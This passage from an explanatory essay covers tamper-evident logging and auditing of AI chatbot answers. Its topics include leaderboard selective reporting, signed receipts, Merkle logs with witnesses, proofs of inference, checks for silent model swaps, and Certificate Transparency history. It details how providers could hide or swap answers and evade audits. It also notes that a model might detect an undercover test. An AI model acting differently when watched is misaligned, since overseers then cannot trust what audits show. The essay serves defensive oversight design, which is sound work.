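
LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. The company, which runs the site, points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes arrive. It also says any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues had estimated bigger boosts from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent: one passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Several of them work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise.

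LMArena is probably right that luck affects scores less as votes accumulate, but news coverage and buying decisions may come in the first few days, when luck matters most. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent selective reporting either. The software developer Willison argues that a company can still pick its highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished, which also hides how good its models usually are.

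Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and cap private versions, for example at three per provider at a time. LMArena plans a milder rule. If a provider has tested more than ten versions at once, the site will mark the winner's score as provisional until it collects 2,000 new votes after release. A log could combine these ideas. The provider would log the answers of every version it tests on the public, and a version's advertised score would use only answers given after the provider chose it.

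The dispute also gives an example of special treatment. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that a ranked model is the one the public can use. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place in April 2025, perhaps because the site had a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". A provider could do the same with a log by sending logged questions to its best model and all others to a cheaper one.

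### Making omissions visible

Take the chatbot that put the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% on 10 March. Its provider could make that forecast very hard to hide by doing things in a fixed order:

1. The provider's software gives the user's question a number, which goes up by one with every question, and logs the number before the model answers.
2. When the answer is ready, the software logs a hash of it, and only then shows it to the user.
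3. The user's app receives a *receipt*, a signed promise that the answer is in the log. The receipt contains the number, the hash, the time and the model version.
4. At midnight, the provider publishes a single hash that fixes all of the day's entries, along with the total number of questions.
5. A few minutes later, an independent public source produces a random number that nobody could have predicted. A published formula turns it into a list of entries to check.
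6. The provider reveals the text of those entries. Any text that it can't produce counts as wrong.

Logging each answer before delivery prevents the provider from waiting for complaints and then deciding what to record. For predictions, this is enough to stop it from choosing by outcome, because nobody knows the outcome yet. For claims, the provider could run its own quick check and leave doubtful answers out of the log, so it should number each question before answering it. Logging first also causes a delay. Chatbots usually show an answer word by word as they write it, but the software can't hash the whole answer until it is complete. A provider that won't make users wait could log the answer as soon as it ends, but a crash or a deliberate skip in the short gap before logging would leave the user without a receipt.

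A receipt gives the user evidence if the provider leaves an entry out of the log. The user's app can later ask for an inclusion proof, a short calculation showing that the entry is in the log. If the provider can't supply one, the user still has the provider's signed promise to include the entry. If an answer arrives without a receipt, the app should warn the user at once, because a screenshot is easy to fake and so is weak evidence that the answer was given. Ideally, someone other than the provider would make the app, since few users will check receipts by hand.

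The running counter lets people compare receipts. If two users' receipts show the same number for different answers, or a number is missing from the log, the provider needs to explain the discrepancy. Outsiders can also compare the daily total with figures the provider gives elsewhere. If a company tells investors that its chatbot handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, but its log grows by only 2 billion, half a billion prompts a day are unaccounted for.

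The random draw must come after the provider has fixed the entries, because a provider that knew the selected numbers in advance could make sure those answers were good. The closing time must also be set in advance, or the provider could choose one just before a random number that happened to select good answers. The random number could come from a public lottery draw or a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule.

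None of these steps exposes a provider that treats logged questions better than unlogged ones. To detect that, testers need to pose as ordinary users, ask the chatbot the same questions where the provider logs answers and where it doesn't, and compare the accuracy. Asking about 700 questions each way would give them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% accuracy on logged questions and 85% on unlogged ones.

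Undercover testers can also collect receipts and check that the log contains the answers they received. They have to avoid detection, but a provider might recognise accounts that ask hundreds of similar questions, and a model might detect the test. Volunteers who share a random selection of their own receipts would be harder to recognise.

### A draft rule for completeness

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a similar order for a different purpose, to let outsiders check whether an AI system refuses harmful requests as its provider claims. SCITT is a published design for services that record signed statements and return receipts. The August 2026 version of the proposal is one person's draft and has not been agreed as a standard.

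Under the draft, the system records an ATTEMPT as soon as a request arrives and before any safety check begins. This stops the system from recording only the requests that turned out to be safe. The ATTEMPT contains a hash of the request, never the request itself. The system must then record exactly one outcome for it: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced something, or ERROR if it failed. The totals must satisfy a simple equation:

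ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

If a log shows 1,000 attempts, 60 refusals, 925 generations and 10 errors, five outcomes are missing. Each outcome also has to be linked to its attempt, because the totals can match even if one attempt has two outcomes and another has none.

The rule would suit a log of claims with a few changes. The draft makes the hash of the generated content optional. A log of claims would have to require it, or the provider could later substitute a different answer. Outsiders would also need to sample the outcomes that contain no claims, because a provider could otherwise hide a wrong answer by recording it as an error.

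Under the draft, the recording service does not enforce the equation, so auditors have to check it themselves. A missing outcome may also belong to a request that is still waiting for human review, so auditors need to know how long an outcome should take. More seriously, if a system never records the ATTEMPT, auditors will see no missing outcome. Kamimura says the draft can't detect this. It also doesn't protect against a provider that colludes with the recording service. The draft mentions hardware that can prove which program is running, but does not cover its use.

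The receipts in this draft go to the AI system's operator, who can use them to prove that it logged a refusal. They give users no evidence against an operator that failed to log one. A log of claims would be better if it also gave every user a receipt.

### How many receipts are enough

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so its true accuracy is 80%. If the provider leaves 100 of the 200 wrong answers out of the log, the log holds 900 answers, 800 of them right, and the system appears 88.9% accurate.

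Suppose that outsiders hold receipts for 100 of the 1,000 answers, chosen at random, and that the provider didn't know which ones when it decided what to hide. Each answer has a 90% chance of being in the log, so the chance that all 100 are in the log is about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 38,000. The exact chance is lower, about 1 in 68,000, because the outsiders can't pick the same answer twice.

Smaller omissions are harder to detect but improve the score less. The table shows the same system with far more answers, so that repeats don't matter.

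| Answers hidden per 1,000 (all wrong) | Apparent accuracy | Chance that 100 receipts reveal nothing | Receipts needed for a 95% chance of finding a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.9% | 1 in 38,000 | 29 |
| 50 | 84.2% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10 | 80.8% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 | 80.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

These numbers don't depend on how many answers the system gives, so 300 random receipts work as well for a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day as for one that gives 100,000.

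A missing entry doesn't prove that the provider cheated, because software sometimes loses data. But users still have the text of their answers, so checkers can see whether the unlogged answers are unusually bad. In the example, about 10 of the 100 receipts would have no entry, and all 10 answers would be wrong. If a system is wrong 20% of the time and the provider lost 10 of its answers at random, the chance that all 10 were wrong would be about 1 in 10 million.

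The receipts have to be a random sample. If only technically minded users collect them, a provider could log those users' answers faithfully and hide other people's. Random receipts are also nearly useless against a provider that leaves only a handful of disastrous answers out of a log of billions. In that case the best evidence is the receipt of the person who got the bad answer, so apps should save receipts automatically, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

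## Making the record tamper-evident and tying it to a model

Receipts and random samples are useful only if the provider can't change an entry after logging it. A chain of hashes makes changes detectable, but to check one forecast, a user would need the hash of every later entry to recompute the chain. For one day of ChatGPT's answers, that could mean downloading 80 GB. A *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes whose single top value changes if any entry beneath it changes, cuts the download to about a kilobyte.

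### A tree of eight entries

Suppose a log holds eight entries, and the third is the chatbot's 70% forecast of an interest rate cut. The provider's software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together. It repeats this with the new hashes until one hash is left.

```
                        top
              ┌──────────┴──────────┐
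            h1234                 h5678
         ┌────┴────┐           ┌────┴────┐
        h12       h34         h56       h78
       ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐       ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
      h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Changing the forecast from 70% to 30% would change h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the top hash.

To prove that the forecast is in the log, the provider sends the user's app three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The app then does the following:

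1. It hashes the forecast to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the published top hash.

If the two match, the forecast is in the log. The provider can't invent three hashes that make a different forecast fit, because nobody knows a practical way to find inputs that produce a chosen output from a sound hash function.

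A *consistency proof* shows that a larger tree extends a smaller one. Suppose the app saved the top hash when the log had six entries. That hash combined h1234 with h56. The provider now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The app hashes the first two together and should get the old top hash. It then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the new top hash. If both results match, the first six entries must be the same in both trees, because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56. If the provider had changed the forecast after the app saved the old top hash, no value of h1234 would produce both top hashes.

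An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, because each doubling of the log adds one. For 2.5 billion entries, that is 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or one kilobyte. A log of a year of ChatGPT's answers, about 900 billion entries, would need eight more hashes. Consistency proofs are about as long.

Linking records by their hashes is older than the web's certificate logs. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a time-stamping service that ties each document to the ones before it, so that even the service can't backdate a document unnoticed. Ralph Merkle had described hash trees in 1979 as part of a digital signature scheme. Crosby and Wallach (2009) applied these trees to append-only logs, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) credits the pair with the key advance, the short proof that one log extends another.

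### Checkpoints, split views and witnesses

The provider regularly signs a *checkpoint*, a statement of the log's size and top hash at one moment. The user's app stores the last checkpoint it received and accepts a newer one only with a valid consistency proof.

The app can't use these checks to find out whether other people see the same log. If the bank held rates, the provider could keep one tree with the 70% forecast for the user who received it and another with 30% for everyone else. Both trees would pass every check. Showing different versions of one log to different readers is called a *split view*.

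A split view is hard to maintain. Once the user's app has accepted the first tree, it will reject the second, so the provider must keep extending both trees for as long as the user keeps checking. If the user and a journalist compare checkpoints, they will have two signed statements that contradict each other. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* compares the ideal log to one written on the moon with a giant laser, so that everybody sees the same text.

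Few users will ever compare checkpoints, so *witnesses* do it for them. A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint after verifying that the log has only grown. Its work is simple:

1. It receives a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the log.
2. It verifies the provider's signature on the checkpoint.
3. It looks up the last checkpoint it signed for this log.
4. It uses the proof to verify that the new tree extends the old one.
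5. If everything is in order, it signs the new checkpoint and remembers it. Otherwise it refuses.

One honest witness is enough to show that the log it sees is append-only. Ruling out a split view takes more witnesses, because the provider could show one tree to some witnesses and another to the rest. If apps accept a checkpoint only when 10 of 15 named witnesses have signed it, two conflicting checkpoints would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

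The witnesses must be independent of the provider and of each other. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines built for witnessing, but one team is responsible for the whole network and wants more independent operators to join. For a log of AI claims, universities, newspapers and consumer groups could serve as witnesses. A witness needs to store only one checkpoint per log, and each check uses about a kilobyte of data.

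Witnesses don't look at the entries, so they would sign a log full of false claims, or one that left out every embarrassing answer. Some also keep no copy of the data, so a provider could get a checkpoint signed and then stop serving the entries behind it. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for websites, lets some of the parties that sign checkpoints also act as mirrors, which keep their own copy of the log. A log of AI claims should have at least one mirror, which would need about 29 TB of new space each year to store ChatGPT's hashes.

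### Serving the tree as files

Newer certificate logs such as Tuscolo publish plain files, and readers compute the proofs from them. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains how this works. The software divides the tree into tiles. A tile eight levels high is stored as an 8 kB file containing only the 256 hashes in its bottom row, because readers can recompute the rows above. A full tile never changes, so any web server can store and serve copies. Readers don't need to trust the server, because they can hash the tiles up the tree and check the result against a signed checkpoint.

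A proof takes more data with tiles. In a log of 2.5 billion entries, a reader would need three full tiles and part of a fourth, or about 29 kB instead of 1 kB. But the reader can keep the upper tiles and reuse them for other entries. Tiles also reduce the storage the log needs. Storing every hash in the tree would take nearly twice as much space as storing only the entries' hashes, while tiles of this size take only about 0.4% more.

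### Anchoring in a blockchain

A provider could also publish its top hash in a blockchain, where everyone can read it and no single party can remove it. This is called *anchoring*. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses it for records of what AI agents do. The software links each action to the previous one by a hash, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 actions, and anchors the tree's top hash.

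They tested their software by editing and deleting actions at ten places in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final action because no later hash depended on that action. Adding the Merkle trees exposed these changes too. Of the methods they tested, only anchoring exposed a split view. They didn't test a log with witnesses, which should also expose one.

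Anchoring is cheap because its cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries. Under the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, one anchor costs about $6.90 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring once a day on Ethereum would cost about $2,500 a year, and anchoring every minute on the cheaper network would cost about $1,200 a year.

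Anchoring a log in a blockchain still requires some trust. Readers must know which blockchain account belongs to the provider. Otherwise, the provider could anchor two logs from two accounts and show each to different people. The blockchain also holds only hashes, so someone still has to keep the entries. An ordinary anchor doesn't show that the new tree extends the old one, so readers have to check the consistency proofs themselves.

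| | Simple hash chain | Merkle log with witnesses | Merkle log anchored in a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted entries | Detectable if an outsider saved a later hash | Detectable once witnesses have signed a checkpoint | Detectable once the top hash is on the blockchain |
| Split view | Detectable only if readers compare hashes | Detectable unless enough witnesses collude | Detectable if readers know the provider's account |
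| Data needed to check one of 2.5 billion entries | Up to 80 GB | About 1 kB, or 29 kB with tiles | The same, plus access to the blockchain |
| Whom readers must trust | Whoever saved the hash | Enough of the witnesses | The blockchain's operators, as a group |

Witnesses are probably the best foundation for a public log, because they check that the log has only grown before anyone relies on a new checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain's main advantage is in disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. A witnessed log can get most of that advantage by anchoring one checkpoint a day in a blockchain.

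### When the cryptography weakens

A log kept for decades may last longer than its hash function stays secure. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to make two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash.

With such an attack, a provider could prepare two versions of an answer, log the hash they share, and later reveal whichever version looked better. Older entries would still be safe, because the provider must prepare both versions before it logs the hash. A stronger attack would let the provider find a new text that matches an existing hash, and so replace any old answer whose text wasn't already public. Nobody has demonstrated this stronger attack against SHA-1.

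If the signature scheme were broken, a forger could create a false checkpoint and backdate it, and a provider could dismiss a real checkpoint as a forgery. People who saved the real checkpoint could still use it to check entries, but they would struggle to convince a stranger that it was real.

The provider can address this by re-securing the log before its hash function or signature scheme is broken. The provider builds a new tree over the same entries with a stronger hash function, and witnesses sign the old and new top hashes together with a stronger signature scheme. This shows that the old log existed in that form while its hashes and signatures were still secure. If the provider waits until after the break, the new signatures show only what the log looked like on the day it was re-secured.

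If a log publishes only hashes, the provider has to hash the original texts again. Hashing the old hashes wouldn't protect against the stronger attack, because the weak point is the link between each text and its old hash. Outsiders can't see whether the provider hashed the right texts, but they can insist that any text it reveals later match both hashes. A provider that had hashed a different text would then have no valid text to reveal. A provider also can't re-secure a text it has already deleted.

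The computing is manageable. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which one large server hashed a terabyte in 800 seconds. At that speed, the server would take a little over eight days to hash a year of ChatGPT's text. Alternatively, the provider could use two unrelated hash functions from the start, which would require another 80 GB of storage a day.

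Large quantum computers would break the most common signature schemes, and the replacements produce much larger signatures. Benjamin and colleagues give 64 bytes for a small signature today and 2,420 bytes for one of the new ones. The increase hardly matters for checkpoints, since 15 witness signatures would still take only 36 kB, but it matters more for receipts because each has its own signature. The signatures for 2.5 billion receipts a day would take about 6 TB, more than twice the size of the answers' text.

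A log's designers should make both the hash function and the signature scheme replaceable, because nobody can be sure which will fail first, or when.

### Signed outputs and published weights

A witnessed log can show that the model version named in an entry hasn't been changed, but not that this version produced the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without users noticing. The provider could switch to a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the weights at lower precision, shorten the model's reasoning, or reuse an answer to a similar question.

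The wrong computation can also run by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely next words, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. The paper also cites tests of companies that host Kimi K2, a model with public weights. At some of these companies, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version.

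The simplest safeguard is for the provider to sign each answer together with the model's version. As Song points out, users must still trust the provider they want to check. Signing is still worthwhile because the provider can't deny the label later. If an employee or a court order reveals that a cheaper model was running that week, the signed answers are evidence that the provider mislabelled them.

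A provider can also publish a hash of each version's weights. If the weights are public, anyone can then check that a downloaded model is the one its developer released. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped release a free software library that signs models this way and can record the signatures in a public log. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that hashing and signing the largest model they tried, the 2.3 TB Llama-3.1-405B, took 32 minutes. But fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used an older signing method that the site offers.

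For a model with secret weights, the published hash is a *commitment*, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. An inspector who later gets access to the weights can check that the provider still has the version 5.2 it named in the log. The commitment should also cover the provider's standing instructions to the model and the settings for choosing words, since both affect the answers. But the commitment can't show that the provider actually used those weights for a given answer.

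### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce evidence of what they are running. When the software starts, the chip hashes it and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A reader can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with a published one. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code on AI chips. If that code also checks the hash of the weights and signs every answer, a reader can trace an answer to a particular model.

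Confidential computing need not slow a model much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text with it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test of the 1–3% figure would be welcome.

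Readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, its internal software, and its resistance to physical attacks. That resistance matters because the provider may have the chip in its own building. Song adds that the method ties the provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Unlike the other methods, though, it would make it much harder for a provider to skip entries if the logging software ran in the same protected environment, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest.

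### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Running a model to get an answer is called *inference*. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that the model the provider committed to produced a particular answer, and the reader doesn't have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The provider commits to the intermediate results of the calculation and expresses every step as an equation. The proof then tests random combinations of these equations. A single false step would almost certainly make the test fail, so the reader can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights.

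Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve, in November. FlashProve has proved that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, while keeping the weights secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation.

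*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system in which producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It can prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024.

At 6.4 cents each, proving every ChatGPT answer would cost $160 million a day, somewhat more than the $125 million estimated earlier for checking every claim. Proving a random sample of 10,000 answers would cost $640. The actual cost per answer could be much higher, because ChatGPT's models are probably far larger than the one Solberg tested.

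Both systems have gaps that matter for a log. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting covers a whole reply, but with a looser test that doesn't check how the provider made its random choices. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider cut short, so a forecast could lose the sentence that qualified it. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the stopping point, but about 20,000 of its proofs would leak enough information to reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits only models with public weights. Each proof is also about 135 MB, which an auditor can handle but a phone user wouldn't want to download with every answer.

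A more basic difficulty is that these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on rounded decimals. The provider therefore has to convert the model and serve the converted version, or the proof will cover a calculation that didn't produce the user's answer. In Solberg's main test, the converted model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The conversion did less harm to two newer models, whose scores on two standard tests fell by less than two percentage points. A log should still report the accuracy of the converted model, not that of the original.

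### Proving only part of the calculation

Proving takes less computation if the provider proves only a random part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divided a run of a model with 70 billion weights into 163 pieces. The software first commits to the results at every boundary between pieces. A random number then selects three pieces to prove, along with the two that contain the question and the answer. This took 21 minutes on a large server without graphics chips.

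If only one of the other 161 pieces is false, a single check has a 3 in 161 chance (about 1.9%) of finding it. Finding a repeated fault with 95% probability would take 160 separate checks. A provider that swapped the whole model would probably make many pieces false at once and be caught much sooner.

The random number has to come from outside the provider. If the provider's software generates it from the commitments, a dishonest provider can keep changing them until the false piece isn't selected. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. The daily draw that selects log entries could supply the random number, as long as witnesses have already signed a checkpoint that covers the commitments.

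In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to the whole calculation, then reveal a few random paths through it, from the answer back to the question. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The method relies on different models leaving clearly different traces. All the attacks the researchers tried failed, but this is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. They recommend the method for repeated audits.

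Song's system, FlashProve-Next, also samples the calculation, without changing the provider's ordinary software. It allows for normal rounding, so the provider doesn't have to convert its model. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text. This is a serious weakness for a log of forecasts, because changing 70% to 30% may take only one token.

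### Why the same question gets different answers

Chatbots choose each word partly at random, so an honest provider's model will often give a different answer when asked the same question again. An auditor who has the weights therefore can't check the record just by repeating the question.

Recording the *seed*, the number that determines these random choices, solves most of the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues used the same seed for the original run and the check, over 98% of tokens matched. The provider shouldn't choose the seed alone, because it could try several and keep the answer it liked best. In Sable, the seed depends partly on a random number from the user's app, and a log could use the same method.

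Some differences remain even with the same seed. Computers round decimals as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other people are using the server. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model was asked one question 1,000 times with random choice turned off and gave 80 different answers.

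DiFR measures how far each logged word is from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have chosen. It gives little weight to near ties and much more to words the model would hardly ever choose. With 300 tokens of output, it could distinguish almost perfectly between a normal model and one with weights stored in four bits each. It had more trouble detecting a slight change in the randomness setting when the provider and the auditor used different chips. The check takes less computing time than producing the original answer, because a model can process a finished text about three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

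A provider can also give auditors a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity. *TOPLOC* reports that such fingerprints detected changes to the model, the question or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy, but Karvonen and colleagues say that its fixed threshold misses small changes in precision. More seriously, they point out that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and produce a valid fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't prove that the model generated the text.

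### Silent updates

If a provider changes a model without renaming it, an auditor who reruns an old question on the new version could wrongly accuse the provider of cheating. A score for "version 5.2" could also mix the results of several models.

Outsiders can detect many of these changes without seeing the weights. Some providers let users see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that these can reveal a change as small as a single step of extra training. For cases where only the text is available, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses questions for which two possible next words have nearly equal probabilities, since a tiny change to the model can then change which word it outputs. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best one that uses only text.

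These tests show that something changed but not what, and the cause may be harmless, such as a new type of chip. They are more useful alongside a log. If the provider must publish a new commitment with every update, outsiders can compare the log's dates with those of the changes they detect, and ask about any change that has no matching commitment.

### A workable check for a closed model

Almost all of these methods are too expensive or too immature to apply to every answer, but a provider could start with a sample. For each answer, it would log a commitment to the full input, seed, settings and weights. After the daily random draw, an auditor would rerun the 10,000 selected answers. If the provider won't share the weights, the auditor's software could run on the provider's own chips, with hardware attestation to show that nobody had altered it.

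Suppose the auditor sets a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers and nearly all answers from a cheaper model. An honest provider's sample would produce about 100 flags, give or take 20. If the provider had secretly used the cheaper model for just 1% of its answers, the sample would produce about 200.

The provider would also have to keep the weights of retired versions for as long as anyone might want to check their answers. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B, each version would take up about as much space as the text of one day's ChatGPT answers.

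## Getting the log required and read

A log does no good if the provider never sets one up or if nobody reads it. Certificate Transparency has largely solved the first problem for websites, because the main browsers now reject certificates without proof of logging. It has had less success in getting people to read the logs.

### The attack on DigiNotar

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate that ties the name google.com to a cryptographic key. A *certificate authority*, a company that verifies who controls a website, signs the certificate. Browsers trust a list of these authorities, and Educated Guesswork points out that nearly all of them can sign certificates for any site. An attacker who breaks into one authority can therefore impersonate almost any website.

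In 2011 an intruder did this to DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) dates the break-in to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the attack. But it had missed one for Google's sites. Attackers used that certificate to pose as Google for weeks, until someone posted it publicly on 28 August. The victims connected from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran.

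The investigators identified 531 false certificates and couldn't rule out more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. The absence of suspicious entries therefore didn't prove that the intruder had issued no other certificates.

### How logging became compulsory

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), proposed the remedy. An authority submits each certificate to public logs. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours, and the website shows this promise to the browser. Anyone can read the whole log. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the website's real owner can find it in the log.

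An authority that makes an honest mistake will log the mistake along with everything else. One that cheats will simply not log the false certificate, so the design depends on browsers refusing unlogged certificates. Laurie, Langley and Kasper hoped that browsers would "eventually" do so. It took years:

- **January 2015:** Chrome required logging for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type. Chrome's early policy page explains that unlogged ones lost their premium status, but visitors saw no warning.
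- **June 2016:** Chrome began rejecting new certificates from one authority, Symantec, unless they were logged.
- **May 2018:** Chrome extended the rule to all new public website certificates.
- **October 2018:** Apple introduced its own requirement.
- **February 2025:** Firefox began enforcing logging on desktop computers, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

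Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates, but few customers would want them. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* explains that Chrome's large market share made logging effectively compulsory. DigiCert (2026), one of the larger authorities, announced in April 2026 that it would log even its test certificates from June, citing Chrome's policy.

Most of the people who keep the system going have a practical reason to take part:

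| Task | Who does it | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting certificates | Certificate authorities | Certificates that browsers accept |
| Running logs | Mostly certificate authorities, along with companies such as Google and Cloudflare | Working logs, without which authorities can't issue usable certificates |
| Deciding which logs count | Browser makers | Safer users, and evidence about which authorities to drop |
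| Reading logs | Website owners, alert services and researchers | Early warning of impersonation, paying customers, or publishable findings |

An authority can't quietly edit its record, because browsers generally require promises from at least two logs, and other organisations run many of the logs. But there are few operators, and McPherrin counts just over a dozen log services. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) showed in April 2026 that Let's Encrypt was the only authority spreading its certificates evenly among the available logs. The others mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

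An AI provider could copy this arrangement by sending its hashes to logs that other organisations run. It would then need fewer outside witnesses, but somebody would have to pay those organisations, since they have no certificate business to protect.

### Symantec

The logs' best-known success began in September 2015, when Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never ordered. Symantec's Thawte brand had logged the certificate just before issuing it. SecurityWeek notes that it was a premium certificate, the only type that Chrome then required authorities to log.

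Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates covering five organisations. Google then found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded with the June 2016 rule, which required Symantec to log all its certificates.

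In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. The investigation that followed confirmed that CrossCert, a South Korean partner that could issue certificates in Symantec's name, had issued 127 certificates improperly. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports that Symantec had relied on audits to supervise its partners. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec hadn't noticed. CrossCert's staff had also overridden warnings in Symantec's software. The software recorded each override, but Symantec had no process for reviewing the records.

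Browser makers then agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates in stages, and Firefox scheduled the last stage for October 2018. Audits had missed problems that an outsider could find in a public log. Finding them mattered because browser makers could put Symantec out of the certificate business.

### The certificates nobody noticed

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs for up to 18 months before someone brought them up on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025.

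Cloudflare was as well placed as almost anyone to notice the unauthorized certificates, since it runs logs itself and offers customers alerts about suspicious certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company admits three failures. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that name an IP address. It hadn't built adequate filters to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders legitimately. And because the alerts were noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two outside reports before acting on a third.

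Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates, and Fina said it had issued them for internal testing. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare calls the discovery "a lucky one". Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't insist on logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs without affecting it.

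A log of chatbot answers would grow far faster than certificate logs, which received about 15 million new records a day in 2022. ChatGPT would produce that many in under nine minutes.

### Logs that missed their deadline

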